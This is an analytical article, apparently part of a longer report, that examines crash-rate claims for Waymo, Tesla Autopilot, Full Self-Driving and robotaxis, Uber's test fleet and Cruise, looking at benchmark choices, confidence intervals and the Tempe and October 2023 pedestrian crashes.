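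Only 22% of the crashes passed: 89 involving Waymo cars, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies. Of Waymo's 89, 64 happened in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rate as 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower (95% interval, 60% to 76%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers, who covered 222 billion miles in the same places and years. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%.

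The sorting involved judgement, but the result does not depend on a few borderline cases. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 203 crashes. For the difference to disappear, the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude 139 reportable Waymo crashes. The 68% reduction may be too low, because around half of human crashes go unreported and are missing from the benchmark.

Kusano and colleagues' early figure for police-reported crashes can also be checked against this result. They had counted 15 in 7.14 million miles, 55% fewer than human drivers, with an interval of 26% to 75%. The later figure of 68% falls within that interval, even though Kusano and colleagues counted actual police reports and the IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes were reportable.

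IIHS's results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. It had 4% more in Austin, but it had only just begun to operate there and the sample was small. Waymo's later data for Austin, covering 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

San Francisco's result is harder to explain, because Waymo's injury data show the largest reduction there, 90% compared with 87% in Atlanta and 71% in Phoenix. Incomplete records of human crashes are a likely cause. Kusano and colleagues point out that California does not require police to send the state database reports of crashes without injuries. In their benchmark data, 68% of police-reported crashes in San Francisco involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. If San Francisco really had Phoenix's proportion, its human crash rate would be more than twice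 as high, and the 35% reduction would become roughly 70%. Kusano and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap came from missing reports and how much from a real difference between the cities.

Which city looks best therefore depends on the outcome measured. In October, Archer (2026) reported for the television station ABC15, in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, that a new study had found the widest gap between robotaxis and human drivers in Phoenix. This finding agrees with IIHS's figures for police-reportable crashes, but not with Waymo's figures for injuries.

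### Disputes over the comparison

In January 2026, Bloomberg published Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. The Argument published a point-by-point reply, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. The reply's author discloses being married to an employee of Google, which has the same parent company as Waymo.

Zipper quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and said that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo employees wrote the mileage studies, and three of the six people who wrote the first Swiss Re study also worked on Kusano and colleagues' paper, whose authors were all Waymo employees. The Argument responds that anyone can download the crash list, and that the journalist Timothy Lee's team regularly checks it and has occasionally found errors.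 Six months after Zipper's article, the IIHS study supplied much of the outside analysis that Liu had found lacking, though it still relied on Waymo for the mileage and the original crash reports. IIHS's president, David Harkey, considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

Liu also called the comparison unfair because Waymo had driven mostly on urban streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. But Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways too and uses human crashes from the same counties, so the objection is better taken as a limit on the result, which doesn't apply to freeways. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

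Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Ordinary taxis always carry a driver, so Koopman would expect robotaxis to cause only a third as much harm to occupants. This could inflate the injury reduction, but airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes are down by the same 82%, so empty cars can't explain much of the advantage.

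Pooling data from different software versions is a more serious problem. Koopman suggested that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since a bad one could make a safe fleet dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that studies of automatic emergency braking and similar equipment also pool systems from several manufacturers. Recent data look similar to the older data. In March 2026, Waymo's page listed 111 injury crashes across nine crash types, against 645 expected, a reduction of 83%. The June figures for the same types are 167 against 989. The crashes added in between therefore number 56 against 344 expected, a reduction of 84%. This is reassuring about the updates made so far, but a future update could still make the fleet less safe.

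Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, objects that remote staff help the cars through difficult situations. Waymo points to an outside audit that found its remote assistance follows industry practice, but the audit does not show how many crashes the staff prevent. Waymo's crash rates measure the software and the remote staff together, much as the 2015 figures measured the test cars and their safety drivers together.

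The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says this is the right comparison for estimating what happens when its cars replace today's driving, and that nobody has reliable local mileage for sober drivers alone. The careful drivers in Goodall's study crashed 33% less than average. If they also had 33% fewer injury crashes, which he did not test, the benchmark would drop from 3.77 to about 2.5 and Waymo's reduction from 82% to about 73%. Kusano and colleagues themselves wrote that beating the average driver does not prove the absence of unreasonable risk.

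Zipper also argues that cheap, pleasant robotaxis could increase driving so much that total deaths rise. Waymo answers that overall mileage would have to grow by more than 80% for that to happen. This understates Waymo's case. With injuries at 18% of the human rate, the driving that its cars replace would have to grow more than fivefold. The calculation is less favourable to Waymo when passengers would otherwise have taken a train or bus.

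Zipper's case is strongest on deaths. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than the human average of one death per 80 million miles. The Argument objects that this compares how often Waymo's cars are involved in fatal crashes with how many people die per mile of human driving. It estimates that human-driven vehicles are involved in one fatal crash every 56 million miles, compared with one every 64 million for Waymo's. Koopman divides each death among the vehicles in the crash, which makes Waymo's share 0.47 deaths.

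None of these calculations is conclusive, because two fatal crashes in 127 million miles are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 525 million. The same problem affects a July 2026 report by Hunter College and the group Open Plans, which found Waymo more dangerous than New York's human-driven cabs, according to KFYI's *Study Shows Robo Taxis Are More Dangerous In NYC* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, notes that a third of the report's statistical case rests on a single crash in San Francisco. In that crash, a human driver hit a line of stopped cars at 98 miles per hour, killing someone in another car, which then bumped an empty Waymo.

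Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman estimates that about 2 billion are needed. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million required by Kalra and Paddock's simplest test, but that test also requires that there be no deaths.

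## Tesla's claims for Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and robotaxis

Unlike Waymo, Tesla sells its automation to private owners. Their cars cover far more miles than any taxi fleet, but outsiders know only the totals and rates that Tesla chooses to release. Autopilot, introduced in 2015, steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles turns, junctions and traffic lights, but the driver must still supervise it. The crash rate for either system therefore measures the car and its driver together, as it did for Google's test cars. Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of FSD, and the company began removing their safety monitors only in January 2026.

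### One death in 130 million miles

In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died in a crash in Williston, Florida. In its statement of June 30, *A Tragic Loss*, Tesla called this the first known death in about 130 million miles of Autopilot driving. Tesla also said that Autopilot with an attentive driver brought "a statistically significant improvement in safety" over manual driving.

The death rate could not support that claim. The 95% confidence interval for a count of one is 0.025 to 5.57, so the true rate could have been anywhere from one death per 5 billion miles to one per 23 million. The human rate, one death per 92 million miles, is well within that range. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had at most one death 59% of the time and none 24% of the time, so even a record with no deaths would not have been statistically significant. A second death the following week would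 have reduced the distance per death to 65 million miles and made Autopilot look worse than human drivers.

The national benchmark also favoured Tesla, whose cars were new and whose owners used Autopilot mostly on freeways.

### NHTSA's 40% reduction

NHTSA investigated Autopilot after the Florida crash. In January 2017 it reported that the crash rate of Teslas had dropped by almost 40% after the installation of Autosteer, Autopilot's steering component. It counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, over all miles before and after installation, whether or not the driver had Autopilot switched on. It published neither the crash counts nor the mileage. A research firm in Maryland sued for them and received the data 22 months after the announcement. Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) reconstructs the calculation:

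before: 86 crashes ÷ 64.8 million miles = 1.33 per million miles

after: 192 crashes ÷ 235.9 million miles = 0.81 per million miles

reduction: 1 − (0.81 ÷ 1.33) = 39%

With 278 crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction is 21% to 52%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The problem is the mileage data. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage at the time of installation, but Tesla apparently supplied the last reading before installation and the first one after. For most cars, at least one reading was missing or the two were far apart.

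| Mileage readings around installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Only the first one after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All, including 135 other cars | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

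NHTSA counted 18 airbag crashes before Autosteer in cars missing the earlier reading or both readings, but counted no miles before Autosteer for those cars. Excluding those crashes lowers the crash rate before Autosteer from 1.33 to 1.05.

The 8,881 cars with a gap drove about 58 million miles between the two readings, more than twice as many as NHTSA counted for them before Autosteer was installed. NHTSA left those miles out of both the before and after totals. This group's crash rate rose by about 60% after installation if all of those miles came before it, and fell by 77% if they all came after it.

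Only the 5,714 cars with identical readings have complete mileage. Their rate rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles, whereas NHTSA had found a decrease. Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for distance and found that the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after Autosteer as before it (95% interval, 1.57 to 3.8).

This is weak evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. The subset holds 13% of the cars and is not a random sample. Its 96 crashes alone give an interval of 4% to 143% for the increase. In the model, cars that drove farther were less likely to crash, which is implausible, and the firm took this as a possible sign that even these records were inaccurate. The subset also leaves out any car wrecked before it could receive Autosteer, which makes the earlier crash rate look too low.

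The study also did not separate the effect of Autosteer from that of automatic emergency braking and other features that Tesla had switched on earlier, and some of the miles before Autosteer were driven without those features. Teslas of the same age that never got Autopilot could have served as a control group, but NHTSA did not ask for their data. The data do not establish whether the crash rate fell or rose with Autosteer. By May 2018 the agency was calling its own assessment "cursory".

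### Insurance claims and defect investigations

Insurers can calculate claim rates from how long they have covered each car, so they don't need Tesla's mileage records. Quality Control Systems Corp. reports that the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, found that enabling Autopilot on the Tesla Model S was associated with 13% fewer collision claims (those that pay for damage to the owner's own car). The institute found no significant change in claims for damage to other people's property, injuries to others or medical costs.

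A 13% reduction is about a third of NHTSA's 40%. The other results don't prove that Autopilot left injuries unchanged, since injury claims are rarer and a modest effect is harder to detect. But the 40% still lacks support from a source with a proper denominator. Collision claims also include many crashes too minor to set off an airbag, so the two studies could differ somewhat even if both were right.

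NHTSA opened another investigation in 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had struck several emergency vehicles. It led to a recall in 2023, in which Tesla updated the software that detects inattentive drivers. According to Reuters (2026), NHTSA had four active investigations into Autopilot and FSD in May 2026. One concerns whether the 2023 update was enough. Others concern cars that ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic, and at least nine incidents, one fatal, in poor visibility such as fog or sun glare. NHTSA uses these investigations to look for repeated failures, which an average crash rate can hide.

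### Correcting for freeways and age

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for miles driven per crash, with and without Autopilot. Between the third quarter of 2018 and the first of 2021, Teslas on Autopilot averaged 43% fewer crashes per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined how much of this difference came from where people used Autopilot.

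A study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, had found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, which Goodall treated as freeways. For manual driving the share was 30%. Among the filmed volunteers who supplied his earlier benchmark, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off the freeway. If the freeway rate is f, the calculation runs:

Autopilot's roads: 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 1.07f

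the volunteers' roads: 0.28f + 0.72 × 2.01f = 1.73f

On the volunteers' mix of roads, Autopilot would therefore crash about 1.6 times as often as Tesla reported. Its rate for the first quarter of 2021 rises from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The manual rate rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual miles already resembled the volunteers' mix. Averaged over all eleven quarters, Autopilot's advantage falls from 43% to 10%.

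Goodall's adjusted average combines two periods with different results. Autopilot had about 2% fewer crashes up to the end of 2019 and 19% fewer from 2020 on. The software may have improved, or drivers may have used it differently during the pandemic. Tesla published no quarterly crash counts or mileage, so nobody outside the company could calculate a confidence interval and rule out chance.

Goodall also adjusted for drivers' age. Under 1% of Tesla owners were younger than 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers, and young drivers crash far more. The adjustment raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. It matters when comparing Teslas with the general public, but has little effect on the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because the same owners drive in both cases.

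In January 2023 Tesla replaced its old crash figures, saying it had found double counting, invalid mileage records and crashes in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* compares the two versions. Autopilot's crash rate changed by less than 4% on average, but the revised rate without Autopilot for the same eleven quarters was 71.3 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with an old figure of 48.7 for cars with active safety features. Autopilot's apparent advantage grew from 43% to 62%.

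Tesla's new rate for driving without Autopilot closely follows its old rate for driving without active safety features, even though automatic emergency braking turns on by default each time the car starts and few drivers turn such systems off. Goodall could not find a definition that explained the similarity.

### Full Self-Driving against the average American car

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car on FSD was ten times safer. In November the company dropped Autopilot's mostly highway miles from the calculation, and its claim fell to seven times safer, or about 85% fewer crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the claim had risen to nine times by November 2026.

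Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD in North America, or one per 5.3 million miles. The sampling error on 830 crashes is about 7%, so nearly all the uncertainty is about the benchmark and which crashes count.

Tesla calls a collision major if it sets off an airbag or another explosive restraint. Its benchmark for human drivers comes from a federal sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Many cars need towing after crashes too light to trigger an airbag, so the human rate covers a much broader set of crashes than Tesla's rate does.

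Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Tesla and the benchmark. This reduced the tenfold advantage to about threefold, and two other researchers checked the result. The same correction would reduce Tesla's later claim of a sevenfold advantage to a little over twofold. Tesla's count includes some crashes in which only a seat-belt tensioner fired, so an airbag-only benchmark may slightly understate Tesla's advantage, but this effect is small compared with the roughly threefold reduction.

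Teslas are also newer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, and most manufacturers added automatic braking and blind-spot monitoring in the intervening years. Some of the difference that Tesla attributes to FSD would appear with any recent car.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised both problems in a letter to NHTSA in June 2026 (Office of Senator Markey (2026)). They also objected to Tesla's rule for counting FSD crashes, which includes a crash only if FSD was on within the five seconds before impact. The Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. If a driver grabs the wheel ten seconds before a crash because FSD has put the car in a bad position, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving. Tesla's data may also omit severe crashes that destroy the equipment that reports them. The number of crashes that either problem removes from the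 FSD count is unknown.

Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that Tesla did not comment on the letter or answer Reuters' detailed questions. In its published method, the closest thing to a reply, Tesla argues that the towing sample is the most comparable to its own major collisions, because about 72% of crashes in the broader federal sample involve only property damage. It concedes that its estimates rest on assumptions and notes that many crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the human rate too low.

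This defends the choice of one federal database over another, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used every crash in that database when, as Reuters found, the same data show which crashes involved airbag deployments. The benchmark for minor collisions is weaker still. Tesla has no national count of them, so it multiplies its national rate for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. Any error in the major-collision rate therefore carries over to the minor-collision benchmark.

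Koopman was harsher in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calling the November 2025 report "marketing puffery". Tesla has nevertheless used its figures to claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year. That assumes FSD-equipped Teslas replace every American vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the one it replaces.

### Full Self-Driving against other Teslas

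Tesla rightly considers a comparison within its own fleet more direct, because the same sensors record both groups and the definition of a crash is the same. Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for European regulators, gives the counts by type of road in North America for January to October 2025. Arterials here are major through roads, and urban collectors are the busier streets within towns.

| Road | FSD: major collisions | FSD: million miles | FSD: per million miles | Manual, with active safety: per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
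|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% (34% to 54%) |
| Arterial | 29 | 201 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% (55% to 78%) |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% (41% to 57%) |
| Local street | 49 | 82 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% (21% to 55%) |

Across all roads, cars on FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than cars driven manually. But 63% of FSD's miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. At the manual rates for each type of road, FSD's miles would have produced about 752 major collisions. FSD had 382, or 49% fewer. This reduction is much smaller than 85%, but it is the best evidence in Tesla's favour. It would disappear only if FSD's total omitted about 370 collisions, nearly as many as it includes.

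The comparison has other possible biases besides misattributed crashes. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and many avoid driver assistance where it feels unsafe. The FSD figures cover only cars with a newer computer, Hardware 4, while Tesla describes no such restriction for the manual group, so some difference in vehicle age may remain. The halving of crashes is therefore an observed association, and FSD's own effect could be much smaller.

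These figures also cast doubt on Goodall's older correction. Among manually driven Teslas with active safety features, major collisions were 3.5 times as frequent per mile off the highway as on it, compared with the ratio of 2.01 that Goodall had to take from the volunteers' data. Using 3.5 in his calculation turns Autopilot's 10% advantage into about a third more crashes than manual driving. If the highway share of manual miles is also set to Tesla's 46%, the excess is about 15%. The highway definitions and the years differ, so neither result is a reliable estimate of Autopilot's effect, but both show that little of the original 43% advantage can be attributed to the software.

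FSD's early figures predicted its later overall rate of major collisions better than its later rate on urban collectors. In the first quarter of 2024, cars with the newer computer had seven major collisions in 37 million miles, or 0.19 per million (interval, 0.08 to 0.39). The rate for 2025 was 0.20. Between 2024 and 2025, the rate on urban collectors fell by 43%, far more than chance would explain. The highway rate rose by 17%, which chance could explain, and highway driving still made up most of the total.

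Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in Europe with no collision caused by FSD's performance. Trained staff supervised the driving. Manual drivers in North America would average 1.6 major or minor collisions over that distance and would have about a 20% chance of having none. By the rule of three, the European record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3.8 collisions per million miles.

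Crash counts for 2026 are higher. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, added three more from federal records that Tesla had redacted. The mileage for these counts is missing, so the record month could reflect a worse system or more driving.

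Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as in the same period of 2025, and reports that mileage grew more slowly than crashes. Part of the increase in the crash rate may come from more driving off highways, which rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%.

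### Robotaxis and 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with human monitors in the front passenger seat and others watching remotely. Former employees told Reuters that staff had spent months filming the service area and labelling its stop lights, signs and pick-up points, work the former employees considered too laborious to repeat everywhere. The service's early record therefore comes from carefully prepared streets and is weaker evidence of how FSD would drive elsewhere.

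On July 22, 2026, Tesla's AI chief told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if that is correct, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3 ÷ 0.38 million, or about 7.9 incidents per million miles. The record was therefore compatible with a fleet almost twice as dangerous as human drivers, since IIHS's human benchmark was 4.06 crashes per million miles, counting only those serious enough to report to the police. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1.5 such crashes over the same distance, and none 21% of the time.

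Tesla also did not define "notable". According to Motorhead's count of Tesla's filings with NHTSA, the driverless cars had three crashes each in May, June and July, so at least six had occurred before the call. They may all have been trivial, but outsiders cannot tell which ones Tesla left out.

Another nine crashes followed in August and six in September, one of which put someone in hospital. The total was then 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about 12 per million (interval, 8 to 18). The crash rate may have fallen over this period, although Motorhead presents the increase in crashes as a sign of worsening safety. If Motorhead's mileage and Tesla's July figure count the same driving, about 1.6 million of those miles came after the earnings call or shortly before it. The rate would then have been at least 16 per million up to the call and roughly 10 per million in August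 and September. There were too few crashes to establish that safety improved, but these rates don't support the claim that it worsened.

One hospital injury in 2 million miles is also too few to estimate the injury rate precisely. The confidence interval runs from almost zero to 2.8 injuries per million miles, and human rates in the cities where Waymo operates range from 1.95 to 6.71.

Tesla's robotaxis had another 19 crashes with a monitor on board, for a total of 43 since July 2025. A remote operator was driving in five of the 43 crashes, three of them since January 2026. In four of those five, the operator took control after the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed on its own. Tesla still reported its automation as engaged in all five, and two of the reports mention the operator only in the written description. Motorhead found no such crash among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo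 and Zoox. Including these five crashes in the software's record would attribute a person's driving to it, but excluding them would omit situations in which the software had already failed.

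## Uber and Cruise before and after their serious crashes

Waymo's and Tesla's fleets are still adding miles that can correct their early figures, but Uber's and Cruise's fleets stopped too soon for that. Uber halted its test cars after one killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, halted its robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023.

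### Uber's crash record before Tempe

Uber began its city trials in Pittsburgh in the autumn of 2016, with safety drivers in the cars. Transport Topics' *Uber's Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles* reported that the fleet passed a million autonomous miles after a year. The total reached 2 million by January 2018, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Uber Selects NVIDIA Technology to Power Its Self-Driving Fleets* (2018). It was about 3 million, according to Streetsblog USA's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018), when one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018.

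The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reviewed Uber's earlier record. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. In one, the Uber car hit a bent bollard, and in another it hit a parked car after the safety driver had swerved away from an oncoming vehicle. The remaining two incidents were vandalism.

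Excluding vandalism, Uber's cars had 11.7 crashes per million miles (95% interval, 8.1 to 16.2), compared with the 9.1 that the Michigan study had found for Google's test cars. Uber's cars were struck from behind 8.3 times per million miles, about half the rate that Goodall found for companies testing in California. Neither rate would have singled out Uber's test fleet as dangerous.

The crash records may have been incomplete. Five days before Herzberg's death, Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, warned managers by email that the cars were routinely in damaging accidents. He wrote that they should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles" (quoted in Sherman, 2018, *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*). That is about 67 events per million miles, more than five times the rate in the NTSB's list. Miller may have included manual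 driving and trivial scrapes. If he didn't, most of the damaging accidents were missing from the records that investigators later saw.

Uber did stand out in how often its safety drivers had to intervene. In March 2017 drivers in Arizona intervened about once a mile, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Gonzalez's *Uber's Autonomous Cars Struggled Before Arizona Crash, Report Says* reports that before the fatal crash the cars were still struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention. Waymo reported one intervention every 5,600 miles or so in 2017, though the two companies probably counted different things. Miller considered miles per disengagement meaningless as a safety measure, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Whistleblower* (2019). But even at one intervention every 13 miles, drivers would have intervened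 about 230,000 times in 3 million miles, so Uber's ordinary crash rate depended heavily on their paying attention.

### What investigators found in Tempe

Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The car could have stopped in less than half that distance without exceeding the software's braking limits.

Uber's software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not establish that she was moving across the road. It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

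The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. The safety driver was supposed to react during that second but received no alert when it began. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

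Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving, because its radar and brake commands could conflict with those of Uber's system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. The Volvo braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

While the car was moving, the safety driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

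People inside Uber knew much of this before the crash. In autumn 2017 the company cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018 managers caught 18 safety drivers breaking the company's rule on phone use, although they rarely checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem. Safety drivers routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, which the software had not been designed to handle. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reported that Uber's cars had failed more often than competitors' for over a year while the company reduced some precautions.

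Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. The software's weakness became fatal only when the safety driver was also distracted, and a crash count could not show how close those two failures were to coinciding.

Uber's one death in 3 million miles is about 29 times the rate for human drivers, which Streetsblog USA gives as one per 86 million. The 95% interval runs from one death per 119 million miles to one per 540,000, so it just includes the human rate. A fleet with the human death rate would have had a 3.4% chance of killing someone within 3 million miles. This is some evidence that Uber's cars were more dangerous, but several companies were testing and any of them could have had the first death. The facts about the software and supervision are stronger evidence than the death count.

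Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph. Even a long record there would not have shown how safe the cars were on a 45 mph road at night.

### Cruise's first million driverless miles

By February 2023, Cruise's cars had driven a million miles without a safety driver on board, nearly all in San Francisco, with 36 collisions and one reported injury. Cruise said its cars crashed much less often than human ride-hail drivers in the city. It revised its figures after the Universities of Michigan and Virginia Tech finished the benchmark study mentioned earlier, which covered 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving between 2016 and 2018.

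The table combines the benchmark rates from Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* with the revised reductions in Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, assuming the benchmark rates are exact.

| Collisions | Human benchmark, per million miles | First claim | Revised claim | Cruise collisions implied | 95% interval for the revised claim |
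|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.9 | 54% fewer | 65% fewer | 23 | 47% to 78% fewer |
| Mainly caused by the driver or system studied | 32.45 | 92% fewer | 94% fewer | 2 | 78% to 99% fewer |
| With a meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | 73% fewer | 74% fewer | 3 | 25% to 95% fewer |

The overall reduction in collisions grew from 54% to 65% because the benchmark changed, while the cars drove the same way as before. Cruise first used a benchmark of roughly one crash per 20,000 miles, or 50 per million miles, and its cars' 23 collisions per million miles were 54% fewer than that.

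Cruise also counted only 23 of the 36 collisions it listed, because it tried to include only those that the equipment in the ride-hail cars would have detected. This was a reasonable aim, but outsiders could not check how Cruise sorted the collisions. If all 36 count, the reduction is 45%.

The benchmark may be too high. The Michigan fleet had 36.2 crashes per million miles and the Virginia Tech fleet 50.5, yet the combined estimate is higher than either because the statistical model assumed that each team's equipment had missed some crashes. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, point out that a crash recorded slightly differently by the two teams might have been counted twice. They also object that Cruise's partners chose a higher rate for the whole city than the one they had calculated with high confidence for a small part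 of it. Cruise's 23 collisions are a 36% reduction from the Michigan fleet's rate, and the full 36 are almost no reduction.

Cruise assumed that human drivers were the main cause of half of their collisions, but it investigated each of its own cars' collisions to decide the cause. The 94% therefore compares an assumption about human drivers with a company's judgement of its own cars.

Chen and Shladover compared crash rates in San Francisco using reports to regulators. Cruise's driverless cars had 44 crashes in 727,000 miles up to August 2023, or about 61 per million miles, compared with 14.1 for Waymo and 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Underreporting makes the Uber rate too low, but Waymo and Cruise reported under the same federal order, so their rates are more comparable.

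Cruise's mileage in this comparison is probably incomplete. The company had passed a million driverless miles in February and expected to reach two million by mid-2023. Over two million miles, the same 44 crashes would be a rate of 22 per million instead of 61, which is still above Uber's rate. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to draw conclusions about safety.

### The October 2023 crash

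Cruise had some warnings before October. In an earlier recall report, Cruise said that a January 2023 software release had introduced a fault that made one of its cars rear-end an articulated bus. In August, a robotaxi collided with a fire engine that had its lights and siren on, and California limited how many cars Cruise could operate.

On the evening of October 2, a pedestrian entered a crosswalk against the signal. She passed in front of a Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph and stopped. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over, so it moved again, dragged her 20 feet and stopped with a wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

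Cruise maintains that its car could not have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Koopman (2024) partly disagrees in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*. The car had accelerated while she was in the crosswalk in front of it, and it took about half a second to command hard braking after she entered its lane. Braking instantly would have narrowly avoided hitting her, though Koopman accepts that some delay may be unavoidable. Dragging her afterward was a clearer failure, since the outside investigators did not expect a human driver to make the same mistake.

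Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) dates the affected software to October 2021, so the fault was present throughout the first million driverless miles. The fault did not affect the collision rate because the cars had not yet encountered the conditions that triggered it.

### What regulators were not told

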